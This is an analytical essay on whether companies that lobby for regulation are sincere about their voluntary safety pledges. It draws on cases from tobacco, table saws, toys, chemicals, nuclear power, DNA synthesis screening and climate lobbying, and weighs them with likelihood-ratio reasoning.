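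The Senate passed the bill on 11 June 2009. Within an hour Philip Morris was publicizing the "high standards" it would now have to meet, according to the tobacco-policy blog post *Philip Morris Already Talking About Its High Standards of Conduct* (2009). Reynolds, Lorillard and several smaller companies sued to block parts of the law. Philip Morris is not among the plaintiffs listed in the FDA's *Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2009). In 2015, however, it joined Reynolds and Lorillard in suing the FDA over a policy that required the agency's approval for some changes to cigarette labels.

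### SawStop and table saws

A table saw has a spinning blade that sticks up through a flat surface, and American emergency rooms treat about 30,000 cuts from these blades a year. SawStop's device detects when a finger touches the blade and stops the blade within milliseconds, so the user usually gets a nick instead of an amputation.

SawStop had not made a pledge like DuPont's when its founders petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission for a mandatory standard in April 2003, before any saws with the technology were on the American market. Selling safer saws was the company's whole business, so it had a reason to keep doing so whether or not it was sincere. Its relevant promises were about its patents, and it made them two decades later.

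The commission moved slowly, opening a rulemaking in 2011, proposing a rule in 2017 and publishing a revised version in the Federal Register (2023). The revised rule would allow any technology, as long as the saw cut no deeper than 3.5 millimeters into a test probe approaching the blade at one meter per second. The commission estimated that this would prevent or reduce about 49,000 injuries a year, and that the benefits would exceed the costs by $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion annually. If those figures are roughly right, the rule was a good idea whatever SawStop's motives were.

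The costs would have fallen on other manufacturers and their customers. Small portable saws make up about 79% of the market and start at under $140, while SawStop's cheapest model costs $900. Redesigning and retooling each model would cost between $100,000 and $700,000, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CPSC Seeks Comments on Its Proposed Safety Standard Addressing Blade Contact Injuries* (2023). At $400,000, that comes to $2 a saw for a company that sells 200,000 and $200 for one that sells 2,000. The office, which speaks for small businesses within the US government, complained in *Advocacy Comments on CPSC's Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024) that the commission still hadn't adequately estimated the effect on small firms.

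Rivals also had to worry about SawStop's patents. When Bosch released a saw with its own injury-prevention system, SawStop filed a complaint with the US International Trade Commission in 2015, and in January 2017 the commission barred Bosch from importing the saw. The complaint is only moderate evidence about SawStop's motives. A company concerned only with preventing injuries would have welcomed Bosch's saw, but an inventor who cares about safety may also need income from patents to stay in business. The complaint is much better evidence of what a mandatory standard would have been worth to SawStop, since every manufacturer would have needed either a license or a design that didn't infringe.

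Opponents of the rule named one patent as an obstacle. On 28 February 2024, SawStop promised to give the public that patent on the day the rule took effect (SawStop, 2024). This was a real concession, but SawStop would have made it only in return for a rule that forced its competitors to adopt technology like its own.

Feldman and Dziak (2024), two members of the safety commission, thought the offer was misleading. In their *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak*, they pointed out that SawStop owned more than a hundred patents. When the commission asked SawStop's chief executive, Matt Howard, about fair licensing terms for the patents outside the offer, he said he knew of none that would stand in competitors' way and that "we are not a gatekeeper". Three months after the offer, SawStop sued the Austrian manufacturer Felder over three of those patents. Felder had developed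 a different system, which the commission's staff had identified as a possible competitor.

Feldman had criticized the proposed rule in 2023, so he was not neutral, but the lawsuit is a matter of public record. It is more informative than the petition or the patent offer because any company that sold the technology would have wanted the rule, and many would have traded one patent for it. SawStop would have given up a good deal more by committing to license its other patents if it meant to use them against competitors than if it didn't. Howard had the chance to make that commitment at the hearing, but he called the subject moot.

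By August 2025 Feldman was chairman of the commission, and he announced that it would drop the rule. He gave one general explanation for several abandoned proposals, listing unnecessary costs and reduced competition among the faults of rules that were no longer priorities, according to Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Declares a Regulatory "Turning Point"*. Under the commission's notice in the Federal Register (2025), the withdrawal took effect on 29 September 2025, and reviving the rule would require a new proposal. The condition for SawStop's offer was therefore never met. Some of the company's patents have since expired, and Felder and Altendorf sell saws with competing safety systems, according to Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices*.

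### Mattel and the 2008 toy law

In August 2007 Mattel recalled about 1.5 million toys worldwide because their paint might contain too much lead. Later that month it recalled some 18 million more because small magnets could come loose and injure children who swallowed them. The company promised to have every batch of paint tested at every supplier, and to test every production run of finished toys before they reached stores.

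That September the American toy industry's trade association asked the federal government to make safety testing mandatory, and Mattel supported the idea. Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act the following summer. It set strict limits on lead and required manufacturers to have children's products tested by accredited, independent laboratories. The House approved the final bill 424 to 1 and the Senate 89 to 3, so Mattel's support is very unlikely to have decided the outcome. In the earlier model *p* was close to zero, and outsiders could learn almost nothing about Mattel's sincerity from its support for a popular law after an embarrassing recall.

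Small manufacturers bore a disproportionate share of the cost because testing a toy costs about the same no matter how many copies the maker sells. Woodworkers and other craft toymakers, who had nothing to do with the recalls, protested that the law would put them out of business. In 2011, Congress eased the testing requirements for small producers.

The law also contained an exception that let a manufacturer use its own laboratory if the Consumer Product Safety Commission found that the laboratory protected consumers at least as well as an independent one would and had safeguards against pressure from the company. In 2009 the commission approved several of Mattel's laboratories. Any company that met the conditions could use the exception, but only a large one was likely to have its own laboratories, so Mattel's smaller competitors had to pay outside laboratories for testing that Mattel could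 do itself.

Critics found it strange that a company whose recalls had helped bring about the law was allowed to test its own toys. Mattel could fairly answer that it had promised in 2007 to do its own testing and that the commission had inspected the arrangements. A company that meant to test its toys thoroughly would have wanted to use its own laboratories because they were faster and cheaper, but so would one that hoped to go easy on itself. Mattel's record after 2008 doesn't show which kind it was, because the law now required the tests it had promised.

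Mattel also received a $2.3 million civil penalty in 2009 for the lead-painted toys of 2007. The penalty is stronger evidence about the company's competence than about its sincerity.

### What four cases can show

| | Earlier pledge | Rule it backed | Who would bear the cost | What it did afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont | Stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed harm | International limits on CFC production | Users of CFCs and small producers | Announced a full phase-out in 1988, sold substitutes, resisted early limits on HCFCs |
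| Philip Morris | Stop disputing addiction in public, discourage youth smoking | FDA authority over tobacco, on terms it helped to shape | Smaller brands that needed to advertise | Used the law to improve its image, stayed out of its rivals' 2009 lawsuit, sued the FDA in 2015 |
| SawStop | None before its petition; in 2024, to give up one patent if the rule took effect | Injury-limiting technology on all table saws | Other manufacturers and buyers of cheap saws | Sued a competitor over other patents; the commission dropped the rule |
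| Mattel | Test all paint and every production run | Mandatory safety testing of toys | Small toymakers | Got permission to use its own laboratories |

All four companies could expect the rule to burden someone else more than themselves, but this doesn't show that the same is true of every firm that asks for regulation. Even in a random sample of four, finding a commercial motive every time would be compatible, at the usual 5% level, with as few as 47% of such firms having one, because 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. These four were not a random sample. Writers return to DuPont and Philip Morris because it is puzzling that a polluter would want a ban on its own product, or a cigarette company a regulator, and a hidden profit is a satisfying explanation. A firm that lobbied for a rule at its own expense and gained nothing might attract less attention.

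The four cases also lack a comparison group. Estimating a likelihood ratio would require cases of industry leaders that opposed such rules and an independent way to tell which firms were sincere. None of these four companies was clearly sincere or clearly insincere. DuPont came closest to keeping a promise, but it did so after its interests had changed.

Timing is a little more helpful. DuPont, Philip Morris and Mattel all adopted or changed their positions after a crisis had made regulation likely. SawStop asked for its rule eight years before the government started work on one. Early support usually deserves more credit, because a firm that waits until a law is coming may only be trying to influence its terms. But SawStop asked early because it had a product to sell. The evidence on ozone also came late, which partly explains DuPont's timing. The ozone hole changed the science and the politics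 at the same time, so DuPont would have had reason to move in 1986 in response to either.

The cases show that a company can profit from a rule it requests and the rule can still be good. The Montreal Protocol and its later amendments ended nearly all CFC production, and DuPont's support made them easier to pass. But the four cases don't show whether to rely on a company's promises where no rule exists, because none of the companies had to decide, after lobbying for a rule and losing, whether to keep an expensive promise alone. DuPont, Philip Morris and Mattel got their laws, which then required much of what they had pledged. SawStop didn't get its rule, but it had made no earlier pledge to break.

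## What happened in industries that kept safety commitments voluntary?

When the law doesn't require what companies have promised, they need another reason to do it. Chemical manufacturers, nuclear power companies and sellers of synthetic DNA have all set up voluntary safety programs, with very different results.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of the American public had a favorable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% in 1980, and few people distinguished one company from another. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with a program called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.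 The codes required certain procedures but not any particular results. For instance, a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled nobody by the time of the study. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another.

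A voluntary safety program can attract poor performers. Suppose membership costs 2 a year and halves what a company expects to lose from lawsuits and bad publicity, because the company can show that it followed accepted practice. A clean company that expects to lose 2 would save only 1, so it stays out. A dirty company that expects to lose 10 would save 5, so it joins. Economists call this *adverse selection*. If outsiders understood the pattern, they would think worse of a company for joining. But poor performers can use membership to look responsible as long as outsiders can't measure what individual members do.

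Since 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency has collected reports of toxic releases from individual plants. King and Lenox used the reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies. Of those companies, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the emissions expected of a plant of the same size and line of business.

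Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, polluted more than comparable non-members and improved more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members began improving faster, while members improved no faster than they had before the program. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped most by directing critics' attention to the companies outside it.

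The evidence that members improved more slowly is weaker than the evidence that they improved no faster. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but few companies had joined or left, so this test had little data with which to detect a gap. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

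The evidence that the program attracted dirty companies is weaker still. Every member of the association had to take part, so most of the companies in the program in 1990 had probably joined the association before Responsible Care existed. King and Lenox also found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join later or that clean ones left. Larger and better-known companies were more likely to be members, but they had reasons other than hiding a poor record. A company the size of DuPont suffers so much from its industry's bad reputation that it might gain from the program even if smaller members did nothing.

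The association later tightened the program. In 2002 it said it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security program that outsiders would verify, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member needed third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) follows 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and finds that certification had, on average, no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic's *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* covers 1,136 plants over the same years and finds no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

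Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest improvement, but emissions are much easier to track. The certifiers may have been checking procedures, which would explain how they could honestly certify a plant with the right procedures and high emissions. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's work with helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise". The later studies make it doubtful that the program has done so, at least for emissions and accidents.

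### Peer inspection in nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, which damaged the prospects of every nuclear utility in the country. Later that year the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends each member inspection teams that include staff from other companies' plants. The scholar Joseph Rees concluded in 1994 that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

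King and Lenox draw on Rees to explain why INPO may have succeeded where Responsible Care did not. INPO had fewer members. Government regulation also limited competition between utilities, so a company that spent heavily on safety was less likely to lose business to one that didn't. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", could also punish a utility that ignored its peers. INPO twice showed the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission could then inspect the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

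Two disclosures can be enough, because an inspector with a powerful ally doesn't often need that ally's help. Suppose fixing a fault costs $5 million and a shutdown costs $200 million. Even a utility that cares only about money will fix the fault if ignoring it creates more than a 2.5% chance of a shutdown.

Insurance adds a smaller but steadier incentive. The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which takes INPO's evaluations into account. A poor evaluation can cost a utility money even if the regulator does nothing.

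It is hard to say how much the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations improved nuclear safety, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was tightening its own rules in the same period. It is also hard to judge whether individual utilities were sincere, since one that feared a shutdown would respond to a bad inspection as promptly as one that cared about its neighbors. A voluntary program backed by a strong regulator resembles a binding rule in this respect, because sincere and insincere companies both comply.

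### Why a firm might exceed a standard that nobody enforces

Many industries have no regulator of that kind. Volden and Wiseman (2015), in *Government Standards, Activists, and the Prospects for Self-Regulation*, ask when a profit-seeking firm would do more than the government can force it to. In their model, the government announces either a basic standard or a high one but can enforce only the basic one. The firm then makes either a careful product or a careless one, and buyers can't tell which. Finally, an activist may pay to investigate the firm and publish the result.

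Buyers will pay more for a product they believe is careful, and in the model this premium doubles if the government has endorsed the high standard. Suppose that the keenest buyer would pay 10 for a careless product, 11 for a careful one without the endorsement, and 12 with it. Each further unit the firm sells lowers the price by 1. The careless product costs nothing to make and the careful one costs 1.5 a unit. The firm's best possible profit is then

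profit = (most that any buyer would pay − unit cost)² ÷ 4

The table shows the firm's profit when the government has endorsed the high standard. If nobody investigates, buyers think the product is equally likely to be careful or careless, so the keenest of them would pay 11. (Apart from the doubling of the premium, the numbers are invented.)

| | Activist investigates | Nobody investigates |
|---|---|---|
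| Firm makes the careful product | 27.6 | 22.6 |
| Firm makes the careless product | 25.0 | 30.3 |

The firm does better with the careful product only if the chance of an investigation is above 75%. If nobody investigates, the firm always makes the careless one. Buyers who realize this will pay only the lower price, so the firm earns 25, less than the 27.6 it would earn if it could prove it was careful. Without the government's endorsement, the firm would earn only 22.6 even after a favorable report, so no amount of investigating would make care worthwhile. A standard the government can't enforce can therefore still change what firms do, provided somebody investigates.

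In the example, the chance of an investigation is fixed, but in the full model the activist decides whether investigating is worth the effort. Volden and Wiseman find that firms regulate themselves more when activists are zealous, the firm has a strong brand and consumers are skeptical. Skepticism helps because skeptical buyers won't pay a careless firm much even if it escapes investigation.

An earlier version of the model, in Volden and Wiseman's *Governmental Regulation and Self-Regulation* (2012), includes lawsuits, which encourage care when penalties are large and a careless product is likely to cause a disaster. Volden and Wiseman think self-regulation worked well for internet privacy, but not for the mortgage-backed securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. Their evidence on privacy is mostly that tens of millions of Americans felt comfortable shopping online, which doesn't show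 that companies were protecting shoppers' data. The financial case is more convincing. Regulators relied on private agencies to rate the securities, and banks could shop around for a good rating. Outside certification may do little good if companies can choose a lenient certifier.

The firm in this model cares only about profit, but it sometimes does more than the law requires. Doing so is therefore weak evidence of sincerity when activists are watching and customers will pay for safety. It is better evidence when there is little scrutiny and customers would rather not pay.

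### Companies that sell DNA

Sellers of synthetic DNA are closer to that second situation. Laboratories order DNA with a particular genetic sequence, and a few sequences could help someone build a dangerous virus or toxin. Many sellers therefore *screen* orders by comparing each sequence with those of known threats and checking who the customer is. Screening protects the public, but it offers honest customers no benefit and may delay their orders.

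In June 2006 a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to order a fragment of smallpox DNA. That summer seven manufacturers formed a consortium to coordinate their precautions and to lobby for sensible, well-defined regulation. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), they wanted robust rules in place before anything bad happened. They were also protecting themselves, because sellers feared that filling an ordinary order could make them party to a serious crime. A 2004 law set a minimum sentence of 25 years in prison for unauthorized work on the smallpox virus, and its wording arguably covered the related virus used in the vaccine.

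The government chose voluntary guidance over regulation, and the consortium, which depended on volunteers, became inactive. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed an automated check that was faster and cheaper than existing methods because no human expert would review the results. Critics said it would be less effective, and the companies dropped it within months. That November they and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol required expert review of suspicious orders.

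Three of its five founders, GeneArt, Blue Heron and Integrated DNA Technologies, had belonged to the 2006 group. They had wanted regulation, failed to get it and adopted the precaution anyway. None of the companies in the chemical, tobacco, table-saw and toy cases had to do that. In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute found that compliance with the government's voluntary guidance was pervasive. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that by 2024 the major sellers commonly screened, but smaller ones did so inconsistently.

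The DNA sellers' record is better evidence of sincerity than Mattel's support for a popular law after a recall, but it has weaknesses. Beal and Alexanian (2025), in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, note that export controls in more than 50 countries already made some screening necessary and that there is no agreed way to verify whether a company screens effectively. A scandal involving one seller's DNA would also have hurt all the others.

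DNA synthesis companies that screen orders pay for the screening and risk losing customers to competitors that deliver faster and ask fewer questions. Beal and Alexanian argue that enforcement would turn this disadvantage into an advantage, which gives companies that already screen a reason to support it. Twist Bioscience and Ginkgo Bioworks, which both screen, have endorsed screening bills. Their support could come from sincere concern about safety and frustration at losing business to careless rivals, or only from a wish to raise those rivals' costs.

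Mehta and Hopkins warn that larger sellers can afford compliance more easily and could benefit from regulatory capture. A 2021 California bill shows how this might happen, since it would have required sellers either to join the International Gene Synthesis Consortium or to satisfy the state that their screening was at least as good. The governor vetoed it, objecting to how it would be funded and to a possible patchwork of state and federal rules, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1864 (Berman)* (2026).

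Companies that screen may also have honest reasons to oppose a law. When an industry working group classified a set of test sequences, its members agreed on whether 76.4% of them were harmless or potentially dangerous, disagreed about 5.1%, and thought the rest too poorly studied to classify. A seller loses legitimate customers if it refuses doubtful orders, and could be fined for filling them if officials later disagree. Beal and Alexanian, who lead a group developing a common standard, argue that sellers have an incentive to oppose strict enforcement until somebody settles which orders are acceptable.

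### The law on DNA screening in late 2026

In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). By early December some binding rules existed, but none yet covered the whole American market.

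| | Who has to comply | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal policy of 5 November 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, who must buy from certified sellers | Loss of funding and up to five years' exclusion from it | Fully in force from October 2027 |
| California's AB 1864 | Companies that make or sell synthetic DNA, or machines for making it, in California | Up to $5,000 a day | Signed 30 September 2026, due to take effect in January 2027 |
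| Proposed EU Biotech Act | Companies that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Up to 5% of annual global revenue | Adoption expected in 2027 |

AB 1864 requires sellers to follow a federal screening framework and to declare publicly that they do. The text of the law, in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), makes most of the framework's recommendations mandatory. It specifies the September 2024 version, which the federal government replaced five weeks after the governor signed the law. A seller that never complied would owe at most about $1.8 million a year. Under the EU proposal, a company with annual revenue of $400 million could owe $20 million.

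The new federal policy has a similar gap. It requires certified sellers to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that a federal agency has tested. But a company that sells only to privately funded customers doesn't need certification and has little reason to bear the cost, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out. The U.S. Congress' *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would have the Commerce Department write rules for private sales too, but it and a House bill on the same subject are still pending.

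The lobbying over AB 1864 is weak evidence of anyone's sincerity. The State Assembly first passed the bill 78 to 0, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee received no opposition. The committee's list of supporting organizations included Anthropic but no DNA manufacturers. Lehane announced OpenAI's endorsement in September, after the legislature had passed the bill. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sells DNA, so the law would cost them almost nothing whether or not they meant to keep their own pledges.

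### Does declining to ask for a law show insincerity?

Chemical manufacturers founded their association partly to protect themselves from harmful regulation, and it remained committed to keeping government out. Its voluntary safety program, Responsible Care, may well have been an attempt to forestall stricter rules. But a member's failure to ask for a law is only weak evidence that its own pledge was insincere, because few companies, sincere or not, ask for one. In the earlier example of a rule that few firms wanted, a firm's refusal to back the rule lowered the probability that it was sincere only from 50% to 46%.

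Not lobbying for binding rules is even weaker evidence about a firm's sincerity when a regulator can already punish the firm. A nuclear utility had little reason to request a new rule, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could already shut its plants. If 5% of sincere utilities and 4% of insincere ones would request one, an observer who thought a utility was 50% likely to be sincere would lower that estimate only to about 49.7% after seeing it make no request.

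A firm's failure to lobby is also weak evidence of insincerity when a law has almost no chance of passing. After 2007, the US government favored voluntary guidance on DNA screening because it was easier to update and needed no new regulatory agency. A DNA seller that stopped lobbying in those years may have done so to avoid wasting money, so its screening was better evidence of its sincerity than its lobbying.

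Outsiders can learn more from whether a company accepts other checks available to it. Antitrust law limited how far the chemical association could punish its members, but an individual company could have hired an outside auditor and published the results at any time. The program didn't require outside certification of every member until 2005, sixteen years after it began. If 20% of sincere companies and 60% of insincere ones would refuse a cheap and competent audit, a refusal should lower the probability that a company is sincere from 50% to 25%. Silence about legislation would justify a much smaller drop.

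## Across many firms, does support for stricter rules go with better conduct?

DuPont and Philip Morris may be unusual, and any one firm's lobbying can have a special explanation. Economists and political scientists have therefore looked for patterns across hundreds or thousands of firms, mostly in American climate policy. They have learned a fair amount about which firms ask for stricter rules, but have hardly tested whether those firms keep their promises.

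### Large firms

*Lobbying for Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2024) extends the earlier audit example, in which the fixed cost drove a rival out, to a market with many firms. The least productive firms close, and their customers move to the firms that remain.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each firm keeps a fifth of its sales after paying for production and pays a fixed cost of 2 a year. A new rule raises the fixed cost to 2.42, and firms with sales below 11 close. If those firms held an eleventh of the market, the survivors' sales grow by 10%. Annual profit rises from 18 to 19.6 for a firm that had sales of 100, but falls from 1 to 0.9 for one that had sales of 15. In this model, when the fixed cost is the same for every firm and rises only slightly, the firms that gain are those with above-average sales.

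A rule that raises only the cost of each unit leaves profits unchanged, because every firm passes the whole cost on to its customers. (In the earlier example of two firms, an equal cost per unit hurt both, since they could pass on only part of it.)

To test the theory, Macedoni and Weinberger used the reports that lobbyists must file with the US government. They started with about 2.3 million reports from 1999 to 2020 and kept the 127,850 that dealt with relevant regulations and that they could match to company accounts. They read 3,086 of these themselves and found 1,434 in favor of stricter rules and 387 against. Most of the others had no clear position. They used these examples to train software to classify the whole set, and it labeled about 33,000 reports as supporting stricter rules and about 1,100 as opposing them.

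Larger firms were slightly more likely to support stricter rules. Among firms in the same sector and year lobbying on the same topic, one with ten times the sales of another was about 0.3 percentage points more likely to do so. Market share mattered more. A firm with an extra ten percentage points of the market was roughly two percentage points more likely to support stricter rules. The link with size was stronger in concentrated industries, as the theory predicts. Firms with a lot of debt or fixed capital were more likely to oppose stricter rules, perhaps because they find it harder to adapt.

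I would not put much weight on the labels, though.

Among the reports classified as taking a side, 79% of those that Macedoni and Weinberger classified by hand favored stricter rules, compared with 97% of those classified by software. The difference in topics may explain some of this gap, but the software was right only 81% to 86% of the time, depending on the method. Because so few reports were labeled as opposition, modest errors could create or hide a small effect of firm size.

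Lobbyists also choose what to write in their reports. Whenever Macedoni and Weinberger could identify ExxonMobil's position, the company was asking for stricter rules. But its lobbyist Keith McCoy gave a less flattering account of its support for a carbon tax when he didn't know he was being recorded.

### Firms whose competitors would pay more

Kennard (2020), in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, asked whether firms support a climate law when it would hurt their competitors more than themselves. In Kennard's model with two firms, a firm gains if the law raises its rival's unit cost by more than twice as much as it raises its own, which is the same condition as in the earlier pricing example.

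When there are more firms, a firm needs a smaller cost advantage to gain from the law. In an industry of ten American companies, a firm gains if its unit cost rises by less than 90% of the average increase among the other nine. If five of the ten are instead foreign and not subject to the law, the firm's increase has to be below 40% of the average for its four American competitors.

Xcel Energy changed sides for this kind of reason. Xcel and other Colorado utilities opposed a renewable energy standard that voters approved in 2004. Xcel then discovered that the standard was much harder on its biggest competitors, which ran older gas plants, and joined the successful campaign for a stricter standard in 2007.

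For a larger test, Kennard used the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The House of Representatives passed it in June 2009, but it stalled in the Senate. Kennard counted a firm as a supporter if it disclosed lobbying on the bill and backed it in public. Kennard estimates that at least 35% of the firms that lobbied on the bill supported it.

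The bill would have made electricity from coal more expensive. Kennard therefore estimated a firm's costs from how much its area relied on coal, and its competitors' costs from the share of competitors in coal-reliant areas. In a sample of 531 firms, those whose competitors were one standard deviation more exposed than average were about 70% more likely to support the bill than the typical firm. A second measure, based on local coal reserves and covering 2,724 firms, gave a similar result.

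A firm's own exposure to coal made no statistically detectable difference on either measure. This is slight evidence against the idea that support reveals past good conduct, since a firm that had already cut its emissions should have had low costs of its own. But the coal near a firm's headquarters is a crude measure of those costs, because about 15% of the 100 firms Kennard checked produced nothing near their headquarters.

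Kennard also predicted how each manufacturer's shares would have performed without the House vote, using their earlier prices and the movements of the Dow Jones index, and compared this with their actual performance. The average manufacturer did worse than predicted, but in many industries a minority did better, apparently because investors expected the bill to benefit them. This supports the idea that costs varied within industries, but Kennard didn't use the test to check whether the firms that did better had backed the bill. Other news in the same days could also have moved individual shares.

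Kennard's results are good evidence that relative costs influence lobbying, but they don't show whether the bill's supporters were more likely to keep their own environmental promises.

### Clean firms and dirty firms

Emissions measure a firm's conduct more directly than its location does. Delmas, Lim and Nairn-Birch (2016), in *Corporate Environmental Performance and Lobbying*, compared the greenhouse gas emissions of 1,141 firms with what they spent on climate lobbying between 2006 and 2009. A firm lobbied on climate in 460 of the 3,194 cases, where each case is one firm in one year.

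Firms with higher emissions were more likely to lobby. Among firms that lobbied, spending was lowest for those emitting about 0.80 million tons a year and rose as emissions moved away from that level in either direction. Delmas and her colleagues conclude that dirty firms lobby to keep things as they are, while clean firms see regulation as a chance to gain on their competitors.

The main example is from 2008, when ExxonMobil spent $29 million on lobbying and the Californian utility PG&E spent $27 million. ExxonMobil emitted 306 million tons that year and PG&E about 4 million. PG&E supported a cap-and-trade system, and in 2009 it left the US Chamber of Commerce because the Chamber opposed carbon regulation so strongly. Leaving is stronger evidence of its support than a statement, because a firm that wanted the cap-and-trade bill to fail could have let the Chamber keep fighting it.

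However, PG&E's emissions were five times the level at which spending was lowest, so it was on the dirty side of the curve, as were nearly all the other utilities that lobbied. In the sectors that supply 348 of the 460 cases, including utilities, chemicals and cars, no lobbying firm emitted less than 0.80 million tons. The clean side of the curve therefore includes roughly 112 cases at most, from sectors such as technology, insurance and oil. Some of those firms may have had low emissions because of their line of business rather than any special effort.

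The data also show how much a firm spent on lobbying, but not what it lobbied for. Delmas and colleagues counted all the spending in any lobbying report that mentioned climate change, even if the report covered other subjects too. A clean firm could have been lobbying for a stricter law, a weaker one or a subsidy.

### What oil companies said and what they spent

Li, Trencher and Asuka (2022), in *The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell*, examined twelve years of the four companies' statements, pledges, actions and investments. They found that pledges outnumbered concrete actions and that spending on clean energy was insignificant. None of the four showed a lasting fall in oil reserves or in sales of refined oil, according to Kyoto University (2022), where Trencher works.

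BP, Shell and ExxonMobil had all publicly supported some form of climate policy, so the study suggests that a company can do so while changing its business very little. But the study doesn't compare them with oil companies that opposed climate policy. If the opponents invested even less, support would still be a sign of somewhat better conduct.

The spending figures are also weak. Kyoto University notes that the companies didn't publish them, so the researchers relied on outside estimates and could find none for investment after 2018. Each company defined clean energy in its own way. A company that invests little in clean energy has broken a promise only if it promised to invest more.

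### What the findings imply for the likelihood ratio

As a rough calculation from Kennard's result, suppose that firms with a cost advantage over competitors are 1.7 times as likely as other firms to support a rule, and that nothing else affects support. If every sincere firm had the advantage and no insincere firm did, sincere firms would be 1.7 times as likely as insincere ones to support the rule. An observer who started at even odds would then think a supporter 63% likely to be sincere.

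The connection between sincerity and cost is surely weaker than that. If 60% of sincere firms and 40% of insincere ones had the advantage, the ratio would be (0.6 × 1.7 + 0.4) ÷ (0.4 × 1.7 + 0.6), or 1.11, and the probability would rise only from 50% to 53%.

Even 60% and 40% may be too far apart for the advantage that Kennard measured. Whether a firm's competitors are near coal has little to do with whether the firm keeps its word. If sincere and insincere firms are equally likely to have such competitors, the ratio is 1. Low costs would be better evidence of sincerity if a firm had them because it had been keeping its pledge, but Kennard's data don't show which firms those are.

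Macedoni and Weinberger's data suggest another limit. If half of all firms are sincere and 97% of those that take a position support stricter rules, sincere firms can be at most 1.06 times as likely as insincere ones to support such rules, even if every opponent is insincere. The limit rises to about 1.7 if support is 79%, the share in the reports they read themselves. These are percentages of reports, not firms, so both limits are rough.

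If outsiders know nothing else about a firm, a ratio slightly above 1 is a reasonable guess for a typical endorsement. The ratio could be much higher for a firm that supports a rule that goes against its commercial interests, but none of these researchers looked at such firms separately.

### A study that would test the connection

A direct test needs firms that made a specific pledge, took a position on a bill that failed, and then had to decide for themselves whether to keep the pledge. Waxman-Markey is a suitable bill because Kennard has already identified supporters, and Delmas and colleagues have emissions data for many large firms. Congress also considered no major climate bill for years afterwards, so firms had less reason to behave well to prevent one.

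Researchers would first collect climate pledges that firms made before the bill, keeping only those with a measurable target and a date. They would record each firm's position on the bill from its public statements, lobbying reports and trade association memberships. Other researchers, who didn't know those positions, would judge whether each firm had kept its pledge. King and Lenox's comparison of chemical plants shows that outsiders can measure conduct this way, although they didn't look at lobbying.

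The study should include only pledges that became expensive to keep. If natural gas became cheaper than coal, for instance, a utility could meet an emissions target just by trying to save money.

The researchers would also have to compare firms with similar costs. The table shows invented results for 200 firms with expensive pledges. Of these firms, 80 kept their pledges and 120 broke them.

| | Backed the bill, among firms that kept their pledge | Backed the bill, among firms that broke it | Likelihood ratio |
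|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 32 of 80 (40%) | 24 of 120 (20%) | 2 |
| Firms with a cost advantage over competitors | 30 of 60 (50%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 1 |
| Firms without one | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 90 (10%) | 1 |

Here, support for the bill predicts kept pledges across all firms only because firms with a cost advantage were more likely both to back the bill and to keep their pledges. The ratio of 2 is therefore useful only to someone who doesn't already know a firm's costs. If the ratio stayed near 2 within each cost group, that would be evidence that lobbying reveals something about sincerity beyond costs.

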